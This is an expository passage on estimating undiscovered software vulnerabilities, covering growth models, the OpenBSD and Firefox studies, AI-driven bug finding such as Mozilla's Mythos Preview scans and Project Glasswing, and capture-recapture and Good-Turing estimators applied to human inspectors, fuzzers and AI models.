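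This matters because publishing a vulnerability also tells attackers about it. Suppose attackers would otherwise find it themselves with probability *p*. In Rescorla's analysis, publishing reduces the expected harm only if

**p × (private harm + public harm) > public harm**

where private harm comes from attackers who exploit the flaw in secret and public harm comes from attacks after publication. If secret attacks would add half as much harm again, *p* has to exceed 1/1.5, or 67%. With a practically inexhaustible supply of vulnerabilities, the chance that somebody else finds the same one would be tiny.

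But Rescorla's failure to detect a decline doesn't show that there was none. For Solaris, the fitted curve implied that vulnerabilities stayed hidden for 12 years on average, with a range of 3 to 21 years at one standard error either way. Rescorla also assumed that patches add no vulnerabilities, and had no measure of search effort except the number of vulnerabilities found, which was what needed explaining.

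In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter tried to settle the question with better data on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers give security a high priority. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005 and searched old versions of the code by hand to find when each one was introduced. This let them track the 87 that were present at the start of the study period and exclude those introduced by later code.

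Reports of these older vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. The next table, calculated from their counts by version, shows why they had to separate old code from new.

| Period | In code from before the study | In newer code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seven versions | 55 | 18 | 73 |
| Last eight versions | 32 | 35 | 67 |

Someone looking only at the totals would see little improvement, because vulnerabilities in newer code almost made up for the decline in the old.

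Ozment and Schechter also tried seven growth models, and only a version of the Musa-Okumoto model predicted acceptably. Using it, they estimated that the rate of reports fell from 0.051 a day at the start to 0.024 at the end, and that people had found 67.6% of the older vulnerabilities. The percentage is less trustworthy than the falling rate because the Musa-Okumoto curve never levels off at a total.

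The strongest objection to the OpenBSD result is that people may have lost interest in the old code. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched, for how long, or how skilled they were. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing vulnerability fixes in Mozilla's software rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. More people may have led to more fixes, or more vulnerabilities may have required more people, so the number of committers isn't an independent measure of effort either.

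Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added Firefox from 2011 to 2020. In both programs, the number of known vulnerabilities per line fell in inherited code, but new code showed no steady improvement. They could count only vulnerabilities that had been found by 2020. The bugs Mozilla fixed in 2026 included one that had been in Firefox for 15 years and another that had been there for 20. Both went uncounted, although they were in the browser for most or all of the period in which it seemed to be getting safer.

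### Is the supply unlimited?

In *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, Spring (2023) argues from the theory of computation that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is practically unlimited. Spring starts from the halting problem. No method can determine, for every possible program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. A method that could label every state of any program as secure or vulnerable would have to know how many states there are, and therefore whether the program stops, so no such method can exist.

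Real computers have limited memory, which makes the problem finite. But nobody could check every possible state of a program using 3.5 gigabytes. Spring calculates that the number of states has more than eight billion digits.

This argument shows that no general method can find every vulnerability in every program, but not that any particular program has an unlimited number of them. Spring accepts that verification tools can prove specific properties of specific programs. The number of bad states is also a poor guide to the number of defects. The function for renewing yearly plans fails on 29 February in all 2,424 leap years that Python's calendar covers, but all these failures come from one defect, and one repair removes them.

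Spring also argues, more practically, that what counts as a vulnerability depends on what the owner wants to allow. For example, a public address-lookup server should answer questions from anyone on the internet, but a private one that does so has a vulnerability. New uses can therefore add vulnerabilities to code that nobody has changed.

Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026), in *Vulnerability Abundance*, go further by writing a program that generates vulnerabilities. It starts with 11 and adds a module containing five more each time it runs, so after *k* runs it has 11 + 5*k*. They answer the objection that this is contrived by saying that they only need to prove such a program is possible. But the number is finite after any given run and grows without limit only if the program keeps adding code forever. Their result is about the inflow of new vulnerabilities and doesn't show whether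 searching depletes the stock in existing code.

Forecasts depend less on whether the total number of defects is finite than on how quickly the number found with the same search effort declines. The OpenBSD data suggest that this decline is slow, if search effort held steady.

### A better finder can look like worse software

Early in 2026, a scan of Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 that Claude Mythos Preview had identified. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of these as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla had also built a much better system around the models, in which many copies of a model search different files and run tests to confirm suspected bugs, so the twelvefold increase doesn't reflect the change of model alone.

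Suppose an engineer treated each Firefox fix as a failure and fitted a growth model to the dates. The average gap between fixes was a little over a day in 2025 and less than two hours in April 2026. When gaps shorten like this, the Jelinski-Moranda estimate is infinite, so the engineer would conclude that Firefox was deteriorating rapidly, even though Mozilla removed more security bugs that April than in any earlier month.

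Of the 423 fixes in April, 41 came from outside reports, roughly 37 from older internal techniques such as fuzzing, and the other 345 or so from AI models in Mozilla's new system. The 78 from outsiders and older techniques are about three times the usual monthly total for 2025, so the AI system can't account for the whole rise. Outsiders may have started using better AI tools too.

A Mythos scan of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, found very little by comparison. Curl is far smaller than Firefox, so a lower count is expected. It might also have fewer vulnerabilities per line, or earlier searches might have removed most of those an AI model can find. The number of findings alone can't distinguish these explanations.

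### Counting against search effort

One solution is to replace calendar time in a growth model with the amount of searching. In the Goel-Okumoto model, the expected number of defects found then becomes

**m(E) = a × (1 − e^(−bE))**

where *E* is the total effort so far, *a* is still the total number of defects and *b* is now a rate per unit of effort.

Suppose a program has 1,000 defects, and a tool finds each remaining one at a rate of 0.001 per hour of searching. The program's owners run the tool for 20 hours a month, then increase that to 400.

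| Month | Hours of searching | Defects found | Found per 100 hours | Defects left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 99 | 980 |
| 2 | 20 | 19 | 97 | 961 |
| 3 | 20 | 19 | 95 | 942 |
| 4 | 400 | 310 | 78 | 631 |
| 5 | 400 | 208 | 52 | 423 |
| 6 | 400 | 140 | 35 | 284 |

The monthly count jumps sixteenfold in month 4, but the number of defects found per hour falls throughout. The owners can also estimate the total from two equal searches. The search in month 5 found 208 defects, 67% as many as the 310 found in month 4, which suggests that each search removes about a third of what is left. The number present before month 4 was therefore about 310 ÷ (1 − 0.67), or 940.

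Like other estimates that treat all defects alike, this one is too low if some are much harder to find than others. It also requires the same finder in both searches. An hour of work by Mythos Preview isn't equivalent to an hour by Opus 4.6, so the number of defects found per hour can jump when a new model arrives, even if the code has fewer defects. Developers can correct for this by running both models on the old version of the code and comparing their detection rates. They can also keep running the old model on each new version, though this gives no information about defects the old model can't detect.

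Later Firefox releases don't clearly show whether the yield has fallen. The three CVEs for internally found bugs in Firefox 150 covered 316 bugs. In late September, *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (Antipov, 2026) reported 76 vulnerabilities. A month later, *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported 167 security patches in Firefox 159.

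These lower numbers aren't comparable with April's. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla has released new versions more often since September, so each one has had less time to accumulate fixes. Mozilla also now publishes a separate advisory for each memory-safety vulnerability it finds internally, instead of grouping them under one CVE. Outsiders can't tell whether bugs are becoming harder to find without knowing how thoroughly Mozilla searched each release.

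Mozilla has warned that AI-assisted development could outpace AI-assisted analysis. If so, the number of hidden defects could grow even while AI analysis finds more bugs every month. Mozilla plans to scan changes as developers add them, which should catch some new defects before release and would also change how discoveries relate to the age of the code.

### What happened when 13 firms got a better finder

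Project Glasswing allows a broader test of how a better finder affects the number of reports. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 firms that had early access to Mythos Preview between October 2025 and September 2026 with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's rules exclude. The method compares how much each group changed after the launch, so the groups didn't need to start with similar numbers.

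Mosk also used 26 large firms outside China as a second comparison group. Some of these firms may have gained access when Anthropic expanded the project in June, so the comparison of disclosures with this group stops in May.

| Outcome for the Glasswing firms | Compared with | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities disclosed | Chinese firms | Up about 120% |
| Vulnerabilities disclosed | Large firms outside China | Up about 40% |
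| High-impact vulnerabilities disclosed | Chinese firms | Up about 150% |
| Share exploited within one month | Chinese firms | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% |
| Share exploited within three months | Large firms outside China | Down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
| Number exploited | Large firms outside China | No clear change |

Timing probably explains much of the gap between the 120% and 40% estimates. The 40% estimate covers only the first two months of access, when the rise relative to Chinese firms was also much smaller than it was later.

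The release of old reports does not fully explain the increase. The median time from reserving a CVE number to publishing the vulnerability fell from 75 days to 22. Clearing a backlog would have raised it. Vendors also took no longer than before to fix flaws reported to them. But Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within a month, most of them still undisclosed. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month.

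Mythos Preview's share of the rise is less certain. Vulnerabilities that firms credited to their own teams rose eightfold, from about 4 to 32 a month at the average firm, but this accounts for only about a third of the total increase. Reports from outsiders, who had no access to the model, roughly tripled. Publicly available AI tools or the attention the project attracted could explain some of the other two thirds. Chinese firms also disclose under different rules, though Mosk found no sign that these rules changed around the launch.

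The lower share of vulnerabilities exploited doesn't show that attacks became rarer. Adding many vulnerabilities that attackers weren't using reduces the share even if the number of attacks stays the same. There are also too few exploited vulnerabilities to rule out a moderate change in either direction.

Finders also moved to other firms' code. Outside researchers who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer vulnerabilities there than researchers without that exposure, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. Part of the fall may continue an earlier trend. Still, this shift means that a firm can receive more reports because another firm bought a better tool, even if its own code and security team haven't changed.

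### Repairs that add defects

Hatton cites experiments in which one correction in seven was faulty. If that rate holds and each faulty correction leaves one new defect, removing 1,000 defects creates about 143 more, and repairing those creates about 20. Continuing until no defects remain takes about 1,167 repairs in total.

If a share *r* of repairs each add one defect, the Goel-Okumoto equation becomes

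**dm/dt = b × (a − m + r × m)**

and its solution is

**m(t) = a ÷ (1 − r) × (1 − e^(−b(1 − r)t))**

This is the same curve as before, with *a*/(1 − *r*) in place of *a* and *b*(1 − *r*) in place of *b*, so *r* can't be estimated from failure times alone. An ordinary Goel-Okumoto model fitted to the example would estimate about 1,167 defects. That is the right number of failures to expect, but it overstates by a sixth how many defects are present at any one time. To estimate *r*, developers have to trace new defects back to the repairs that introduced them, which has all the difficulties of SZZ.

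The Littlewood-Verrall model can represent a program that gets worse, but it doesn't separate the effects of bad repairs from those of new code or harder use. The table below lists ways to adjust a growth model for each kind of change.

| What changes | Adjustment | Extra data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers add code | Model the defects from each release separately, or add an inflow to the pool | When each defect entered the code, and how much code each release added |
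| People search more or less | Replace calendar time with search effort | Hours or computing used, including searches that found nothing |
| A better finder arrives | Give each finder its own detection rate | Who or what found each defect, and results from both finders on the same version |
| Repairs add defects | Include the share of faulty repairs | Links from new defects to the repairs that caused them |

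Data on search effort should be easier to collect now than it was for OpenBSD. Nobody knew how many hours volunteers had spent reading OpenBSD's code, but a company that searches with AI models can log every run, including which files it covered, what it cost and whether it found anything. If Mozilla published such a log alongside its fixes, outsiders could calculate whether each new bug in Firefox takes more searching to find than the last.

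## How can the overlap between finders reveal defects that nobody found?

If two people search the same code separately, the number of defects they both find helps to estimate how many they both missed. This estimate doesn't require a record of how hard anyone searched. It is usually too low, because defects that are easy for one person to find tend to be easy for the other too. In tests on documents with known defects, three common estimators were typically 36% to 52% too low with two inspectors. With four or more inspectors, the better methods were typically off by 5% to 16%.

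### From frogs to code reviewers

Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, explains capture-recapture using a pond with an unknown number of frogs. Someone catches 41 frogs, puts bands on them and lets them go. A week later the same person catches 62 frogs, and six of them have bands. If bands are as common in the second catch as in the whole pond, then 6/62 = 41/N, and the pond has about 424 frogs. In general,

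**N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m**

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches and *m* is the number of animals in both. Statisticians call this the *Lincoln-Petersen estimator*. It is very sensitive when *m* is small. With five banded frogs the estimate would be 508, with seven it would be 363, and with none it would be infinite. Chapman's correction reduces the error in small samples and always gives a finite answer:

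**N = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1**

For the pond, this gives 377 frogs.

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 defects in a program and another finds 15, including 10 that the first also found. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) presents this situation as a table with one unknown number.

| | Second reviewer found it | Second reviewer missed it |
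|---|---|---|
| First reviewer found it | 10 | 10 |
| First reviewer missed it | 5 | ? |

The second reviewer found half of the 20 defects that the first had found. If the second reviewer was just as good at finding the defects that the first had missed, the 5 in the bottom row are half of those. Then another 5 are still hidden, and the program has 30 defects, which equals 20 × 15 ÷ 10.

A company can treat its own engineers as one finder and outside researchers as the other. In an example from Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count*, the engineers find 40 bugs in a year and outsiders find 20, with 4 in common. The formula gives an estimated total of 40 × 20 ÷ 4 = 200 bugs. The post gives 100 because it calculates the outsiders' detection rate by dividing the 4 shared bugs by the outsiders' own 20 finds. The rate should be 10%, because the outsiders found 4 of the engineers' 40 bugs.

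The estimate depends on these conditions:

- The code stays the same. If the engineers repair their 40 bugs before the outsiders start, the outsiders can't find them again, and the estimate becomes much too high.
- The reviewers work separately. If they share notes, they will agree more often, and the estimate will be too low.
- Someone can tell when two reports describe the same defect.
- The reports are correct. If 5 of the first reviewer's 20 finds were false alarms that the second reviewer did not report, the estimate should be 15 × 15 ÷ 10, or about 23, and not 30.
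- At least one of the reviewers is equally likely to find every defect. One reviewer can be much more skilled than the other, as long as this holds.

### Why the estimate is usually too low

The last condition almost never holds, because some defects are much harder to find than others. Suppose a program has 50 easy defects and 50 hard ones, and each of two reviewers has an 80% chance of finding each easy defect and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. Each reviewer finds about 45 defects, mostly the same easy ones. The next table compares this program with one where each reviewer has a 45% chance of finding each defect, and with one where the reviewers are specialists who each find 80% of the 50 defects in their own field and 10% of the other 50.

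| | Each reviewer finds | Both find | Estimated total | Estimated hidden | Actually hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All defects equally hard | 45 | 20 | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Half easy, half hard | 45 | 32.5 | 62 | 5 | 42.5 |
| Reviewers are specialists | 45 | 8 | 253 | 171 | 18 |

When half of the defects are hard, the reviewers find so many of the same defects that the search looks almost complete, although they have missed 42.5% of the defects. A pair of specialists finds more defects than the other pairs, but their findings overlap so little that the estimate is two and a half times too high.

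The estimate also leaves out any defect that neither reviewer could recognise. Microsoft's example is cross-site request forgery, an attack in which one website makes a visitor's browser send commands to another. Before anyone had thought of this attack, comparing bug lists could not have shown how many programs were vulnerable to it.

### Using more than two reviewers

With several reviewers, the most informative defects are the ones that only one or two of them found. A defect that everyone found reveals little about what they all missed. Anne Chao used this to derive a lower bound on the number of hidden defects:

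**hidden defects ≥ (k − 1)/k × f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)**

Here *k* is the number of reviewers, f₁ is the number of defects that exactly one of them found, and f₂ is the number that exactly two found. The two sides are about equal if all defects are equally hard to find. If some are harder to find than others, the true number is higher, because the hardest defects add more to the group that nobody found than to the groups that one or two reviewers found.

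If five reviewers search the program with 50 easy and 50 hard defects, they will find about 70. About 17 of those will be on only one reviewer's list and 6 on exactly two. Chao's formula gives 4/5 × 17² ÷ 12, or about 19 hidden defects, for an estimated total of 89. That is still below the actual 100, but much closer than the estimate of 62 from two reviewers.

The *jackknife* estimates the number of hidden defects from what the team would have lost if one reviewer had stayed away. Leaving out each of the five in turn loses 17/5 = 3.4 defects on average. The simplest version assumes that the number missed is inversely proportional to the number of reviewers, which leads to

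**hidden defects ≈ f₁ × (k − 1)/k**

or about 14 in the example, for a total of 84. More elaborate versions also use the number of defects that two or more reviewers found.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) sorts the estimators by what they allow to vary.

| Model | Can some defects be harder to find? | Can some reviewers be better? | Estimators |
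|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | No | No | Maximum likelihood |
| Mt | No | Yes | Lincoln-Petersen, Chapman |
| Mh | Yes | No | Jackknife, Chao |
| Mth | Yes | Yes | Another version of Chao's |

The *t* stands for time, since animals are easier to catch on some days than on others, and the *h* stands for heterogeneity. (Geer's column mistakenly swaps the meanings of Mt and Mh.) Even Mth assumes that a better reviewer is better at finding every kind of defect, so none of the four models fits a team of specialists.

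### Searching twice and planting defects

A single finder can also produce an estimate from two equal searches, as with the tool that found 310 defects in one month and 208 in the next. If someone removes whatever the first search finds, the general formula is

**N = n₁² ÷ (n₁ − n₂)**

In Geer's example, someone removes 78 frogs from a pond, then 57 more in a second hunt of the same length. The pond started with about 290 frogs, which is 78² divided by 21, the difference between the two catches. This calculation is the Goel-Okumoto growth model reduced to two data points.

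This *removal* method doesn't require anyone to match two lists, but the estimate depends on a small difference between two uncertain numbers. If the second hunt had caught 67 frogs, the estimate would have been 553. The method also gives the same underestimate as before when some defects are easier to find than others. One reviewer who searches the program with 50 easy and 50 hard defects will find 45 the first time and 12.5 the second, so the estimate is 45² ÷ 32.5, which is again 62.

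Geer wanted to use these methods to settle whether software has so many vulnerabilities that fixing some hardly reduces the number left. The suggestion was to have three or more teams independently try to break into the same system. In 2015, Geer knew of nobody who had used capture-recapture to estimate how many vulnerabilities remained undiscovered.

*Defect seeding* replaces one of the finders with a set of planted defects. Mills, who proposed it in 1972, had programmers add artificial defects before testing. Suppose they plant 50, and the testers find 40 of those (80%) and 24 real ones. If the testers also found 80% of the real defects, there were 24 ÷ 0.8 = 30 real defects, and 6 are still hidden.

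It is hard to invent defects that resemble real ones. Briand and colleagues cite an argument by John Musa and others that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones, which would make the estimate too low. If the testers in the example found only 40% of the real defects, there were 60, not the estimated 30. In 1973, Basin avoided this problem by replacing the planted defects with the defects a second tester found, which turns seeding back into capture-recapture.

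### Tests with known defects

Researchers at Bell Labs began using capture-recapture in *inspections*, where several people read a design or program separately before they meet to discuss it (Eick and colleagues, 1992, 1993). Nobody knew how many defects the designs contained, so the researchers asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors thought they did, but people who have missed the same defects would probably find a low estimate plausible.

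Briand and colleagues tested the estimates on data from experiments in which software professionals at NASA inspected eight requirements documents, which describe what a program should do. Each document contained 15 to 29 known defects and was inspected by six to eight people. Briand and colleagues treated every possible group of two or more of these people as a separate inspection and compared each estimate with the true number of defects. The table gives the median errors for small groups.

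| Inspectors | M0 | Mt | Jackknife (Mh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% too low | 45% too low | 52% too low |
| 3 | 28% too low | 34% too low | 28% too low |

With at least four inspectors, the models that allow some defects to be harder to find than others had median errors of 5% to 16%, or one to four defects in a document with 28. Allowing for differences between inspectors helped much less, perhaps because these inspectors were all experienced. Briand and colleagues recommend using the jackknife with at least four inspectors. Chao's estimators had smaller typical errors in some cases but were occasionally far off, and the worst estimate from any group of three inspectors was 15 times the true number.

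Briand and colleagues concluded that scaling up low estimates doesn't work. If estimates from two inspectors are usually half the true number, for example, this correction would double them. The researchers corrected each document's estimate using the typical error on the other documents. This removed most of the average error, but it also magnified the random variation and made estimates that had been about right much too high.

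The number of defects matters less to the estimate than the number of inspectors. Briand and colleagues found that estimates improved little once a document had 12 defects. In *The Effect of the Number of Defects on Estimates Produced by Capture-Recapture Models*, Walia and Carver (2008) put the minimum at 10 to 23 defects, depending on the estimator.

The true errors could be larger than these results suggest. People had found the known defects in the NASA documents in later stages of development, so the total leaves out any that nobody found. Requirements documents are also much shorter and simpler than most programs.

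*Defect Content Estimation for Inspections* (Padberg, 2002) cites the study by Briand and colleagues as evidence that the existing estimates are "far too unreliable". That seems fair for teams of two or three. Briand and colleagues also mention a study in which inspectors guessed what share of the defects they had found, and their guesses had a median error of zero. Asking the inspectors is therefore a serious alternative to capture-recapture, though a guess is harder for anyone else to check.

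Another way to deal with hard and easy defects is to group them by difficulty and estimate each group separately. Vander Wiel and Votta (1993), in *Assessing software designs using capture-recapture methods*, found that this improved estimates in simulated design reviews that broke the usual assumptions. It works only if every group contains some defects that more than one reviewer found. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, tried something similar on a text with 38 planted spelling and grammar mistakes. The ordinary estimate was too low, and separating the mistakes that many readers had found from those that few had found brought it closer to 38.

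### Deciding whether to inspect again

An estimate can be wrong and still lead to the right decision. Suppose a team wants each inspection to find at least 57% of the defects, and inspects again if it falls short. If the inspectors find 20 out of 30 defects, they have found 67% and can stop. An estimate of 24 defects in total is 20% too low, but they would still stop, because they would think they had found 83%.

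El-Emam and Laitenberger tested how often this works with two inspectors. They simulated 1,000 inspections of a document with 30 defects under each of 48 conditions, which differed in how hard the defects were to find and how skilled the inspectors were. They preferred Chapman's estimator because it always gave an answer, whereas Lincoln-Petersen failed in up to 977 of a condition's 1,000 runs because the two inspectors had found no defects in common. But in the condition where Lincoln-Petersen failed most often, Chapman's estimate was typically 90% too low.

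Using Chapman's estimate to decide whether to inspect again was right more often than never inspecting again in 39 of the 48 conditions. Never inspecting again is a low standard for comparison, because the inspectors had usually missed too many defects. According to the published results, always inspecting again would have been right more often than using the estimate in 38 of the 48 conditions.

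The worst errors came from defects that were hard to find. In one condition, two skilled inspectors searched a document with 10 easy defects and 20 hard ones. They typically found about 12 of the 30, but Chapman's estimate of the total was only 14, so they seemed to have found nearly 90%. The estimate led to the right decision in only 19 of the 1,000 runs.

### Checking whether finders miss the same things

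Two reviewers can't tell from their own lists whether they share blind spots, because neither list includes the defects that both missed. A third reviewer can find some of those defects. Suppose the third finds 20 defects, and the other two each found 10 of those. If the first two were independent, they should have about 5 of the 20 in common. If they have 8 in common, they tend to find and miss the same defects. Applied to these 20 alone, Lincoln-Petersen would give 10 × 10 ÷ 8, or 12.5, which shows how far their joint estimate can fall below the true number. The same check works for any finders, including AI models.

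The check can't detect a blind spot that all three reviewers share. It also can't show whether the first two reviewers influenced each other or some defects are harder to find, but the estimate is too low in either case.

*Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model* (Chun, 2006) builds correlations between inspectors into the estimate. The method uses a correlation matrix, a table of how closely the results of each pair of inspectors agree. In a numerical analysis, it did better than models that assume independence. It needs more data than the simpler methods because it has to account for every pair. Five inspectors form ten pairs, and a typical inspection finds only a few dozen defects.

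*Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections* points out that most inspection studies report only a single best estimate. A range would be more useful, but an ordinary confidence interval accounts only for random variation. In the example with 50 easy and 50 hard defects, adding more defects in the same proportions would narrow the interval, but the estimate would still be 38% too low.

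### The chance of finding something new

A fuzzer can run 100 million tests in a day, so it produces far more data than any team of inspectors. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) compares the fuzzer to an ecologist collecting insects in a rainforest. Each test input is an insect, and the path it takes through the program is its species. Even after a long search, some species will be missing from the collection, and the number of species found only once or twice helps estimate how many are missing.

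The *Good-Turing estimator* gives the chance that the next input reveals something new:

**chance of something new ≈ f₁ ÷ n**

where *n* is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of paths that exactly one input took. To see why, pick one of the *n* inputs at random and imagine that it came last. It would have revealed a new path only if no other input had taken the same one, and that is true of f₁ of the *n* inputs. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the formula to Alan Turing and I.J. Good, who worked on breaking Germany's Enigma cipher in the Second World War.

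Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used program for reading images. The table shows the results after 12 and 24 hours. Its last row is calculated with Chao's formula, with paths in place of defects and inputs in place of reviewers.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths found | 4,944 | About 5,090 |
| Paths that one input took | 447 | 95 |
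| Paths that two inputs took | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 8 in 10 million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.6 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Estimated number of paths still to find | 1,427 | 107 |

By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths. After 12 hours, the estimate was that 1,427 paths were still unfound, and AFL went on to find about 450 more. After 24 hours, the estimate was 107, and AFL went on to find about 300 more. The first estimate therefore seems to have been much too high, and the second was too low. One reason is that AFL keeps inputs that reach new paths and makes variations of them. This keeps changing the odds of finding each path, but the formulas assume they are fixed.

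AFL never crashed the program. Since the first crash would also count as a new discovery, the chance of a new discovery is an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash. Böhme calls the chance of a crash the *residual risk*. It resembles a failure rate more than a count of defects, so very rare defects hardly affect it. The Good-Turing estimator can work well even when some defects are far rarer than others, because it doesn't need to count the rarest ones. But the estimate applies only to inputs that this fuzzer would generate, and an attacker will look for different ones.

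Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found that the usual way of applying the Good-Turing estimator greatly overstates the risk. Testers often count small pieces of code instead of whole paths, and a single input can run hundreds of pieces. In their example, a program's 100th input is the first to enter a rarely used section. The number of pieces that only one input has run jumps from 4 to 1,021, so the estimated probability of something new becomes 1,021 ÷ 100, or more than 10, even though a probability cannot exceed 1.

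The chance of reaching new code can instead be estimated by counting the inputs that ran at least one piece of code that no other input ran. The example has three such inputs, which gives a chance of 3%. On eight real programs, this method reduced the typical error in the estimate to about a fifth of its previous size. A tester who stops when the estimate falls below a chosen limit would also waste about a seventh as much time.

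Reaching new code is still much more common than finding a bug. Lee and Böhme tested four programs in which the fuzzer eventually found bugs, and compared the estimates with how often bugs appeared. The older method overstated the risk by a factor of roughly 125 to 3,600, and the new one by roughly 40 to 350. A tester can use either as a cautious upper limit, but neither predicts well how soon the next bug will appear.

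These tests used a fuzzer that doesn't learn from its results. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* explains why testers can't directly estimate the residual risk for a fuzzer that does learn, such as AFL in its normal mode. Lee and Böhme tried three estimators designed for fuzzers that learn. One used only the inputs since the fuzzer last changed its starting material, and it understated the chance of reaching new code by a factor of at least 100 in all eight programs. Their own estimator overstated that chance by a factor of 2 to nearly 700. An overestimate wastes testing time, but the underestimate could lead a tester to stop while the fuzzer is still regularly reaching new code.

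## Does the overlap method work when the finders are AI models?

Overlap between AI models gives estimates that are much too low, because the models tend to miss the same defects. In a test with 95 known vulnerabilities, comparing two searches by the same model would typically have given an estimated total of 44 to 49. Using one search from each of four different models would have raised the estimate to about 70.

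Capture-recapture with AI finders is still rare. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) mentions two attempts. One tried to measure how complete an AI security audit was. The other used AI judges and gave ranges too wide to be more useful than a simple count.

### A test with 95 known vulnerabilities

In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested ten small or inexpensive AI models on 95 published vulnerabilities in eight open-source projects. Their company, AISLE, had found these vulnerabilities with its own AI system. They gave the models the old code and told them which files to search, but not what to look for. Each model made four passes with a short briefing about the code and four without. Another AI model checked whether each report described the right vulnerability, with the same cause and consequences.

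The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 vulnerabilities in four passes. One pass from each of the four leading models found 68 on average, while four passes by one of those models found about 60. Together, the forty passes with the briefing found 84. Twenty-one vulnerabilities were found by every model and 11 by none. If the models had the same success rates but independent results, the expected numbers would be 0.2 and 0.03.

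We can use these results to see what capture-recapture would have estimated if nobody had known the total. On average, a model found 50.4 vulnerabilities in four passes and 68% as many in one pass, so S₁, the average for one pass, is 34.2. About 38% of the 50.4 turned up in all four passes. These figures imply that two passes together found between 42.0 and 44.4, which is S₂. Adding two passes counts their shared finds twice, so the expected overlap is 2S₁ − S₂ and the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is

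**N = S₁² ÷ (2S₁ − S₂)**

or between 44 and 49. This is fewer than the model would typically find by simply running twice more.

| Search | Found | Estimated total | Estimated hidden | Actually hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two passes by one average model | 42–44 | 44–49 | 2–4 | 51–53 |
| Four passes by one average model | 50 | 52–63 | 2–12 | 45 |
| One pass by each of the four leading models | 68 | 70 | 2 | 27 |

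The second row uses the jackknife. The third assumes that each leading model found 68% of its four-pass total in a single pass. It gives the total number of vulnerabilities for which four independent finders would together find 68. If finders that good had been independent, they would have found about 85 of the 95 vulnerabilities.

Using different models is clearly better than running one model repeatedly for finding vulnerabilities. Twelve passes split across three cheap models found 70 vulnerabilities for $66, while four passes by GPT-5.6 luna found 65 for $128. But the overlap estimate from different models can still make a search look almost finished when more than a quarter of the vulnerabilities haven't been found.

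The true errors could be even larger. An AI system originally found all 95 vulnerabilities, so the test excludes any that AI can't find. *SWE-Test* (2026) calls success against a fixed list a biased measure because no such list is complete. On the other hand, all ten models used the same prompts and checking steps, which may have made their results more alike than those of ten separate products. The researchers also left out the strongest models.

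A smaller test included a stronger one. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, gave three models the files containing six bugs linked to Claude Mythos Preview, with three attempts at each. GPT-5.5 found three of the bugs, a Claude model found one of those three, and Kimi K2 found none. The overlap between GPT-5.5 and Claude gives 3 × 1 ÷ 1 = 3, which would suggest that nothing was left. (David and Gervais call the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier they list belongs to the much older Opus 4.)

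The overlap method can't produce an estimate when both finders find nothing, because its formula gives 0 × 0 ÷ 0. In August 2026, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that neither Mythos nor OpenAI's Codex Security could find anything more in curl. According to Fort, in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, AISLE's system found six vulnerabilities there within days, though this is a vendor's account of its own success.

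### Why independent people make the same mistakes

Finders who work separately can still miss the same defects. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment with human programmers, published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities separately write the missile-interceptor program that Ron and colleagues later gave to coding agents, then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs.

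The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. About half of the defects involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these angles.

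Some supporters of running several versions of a program together criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misrepresenting what it had done.

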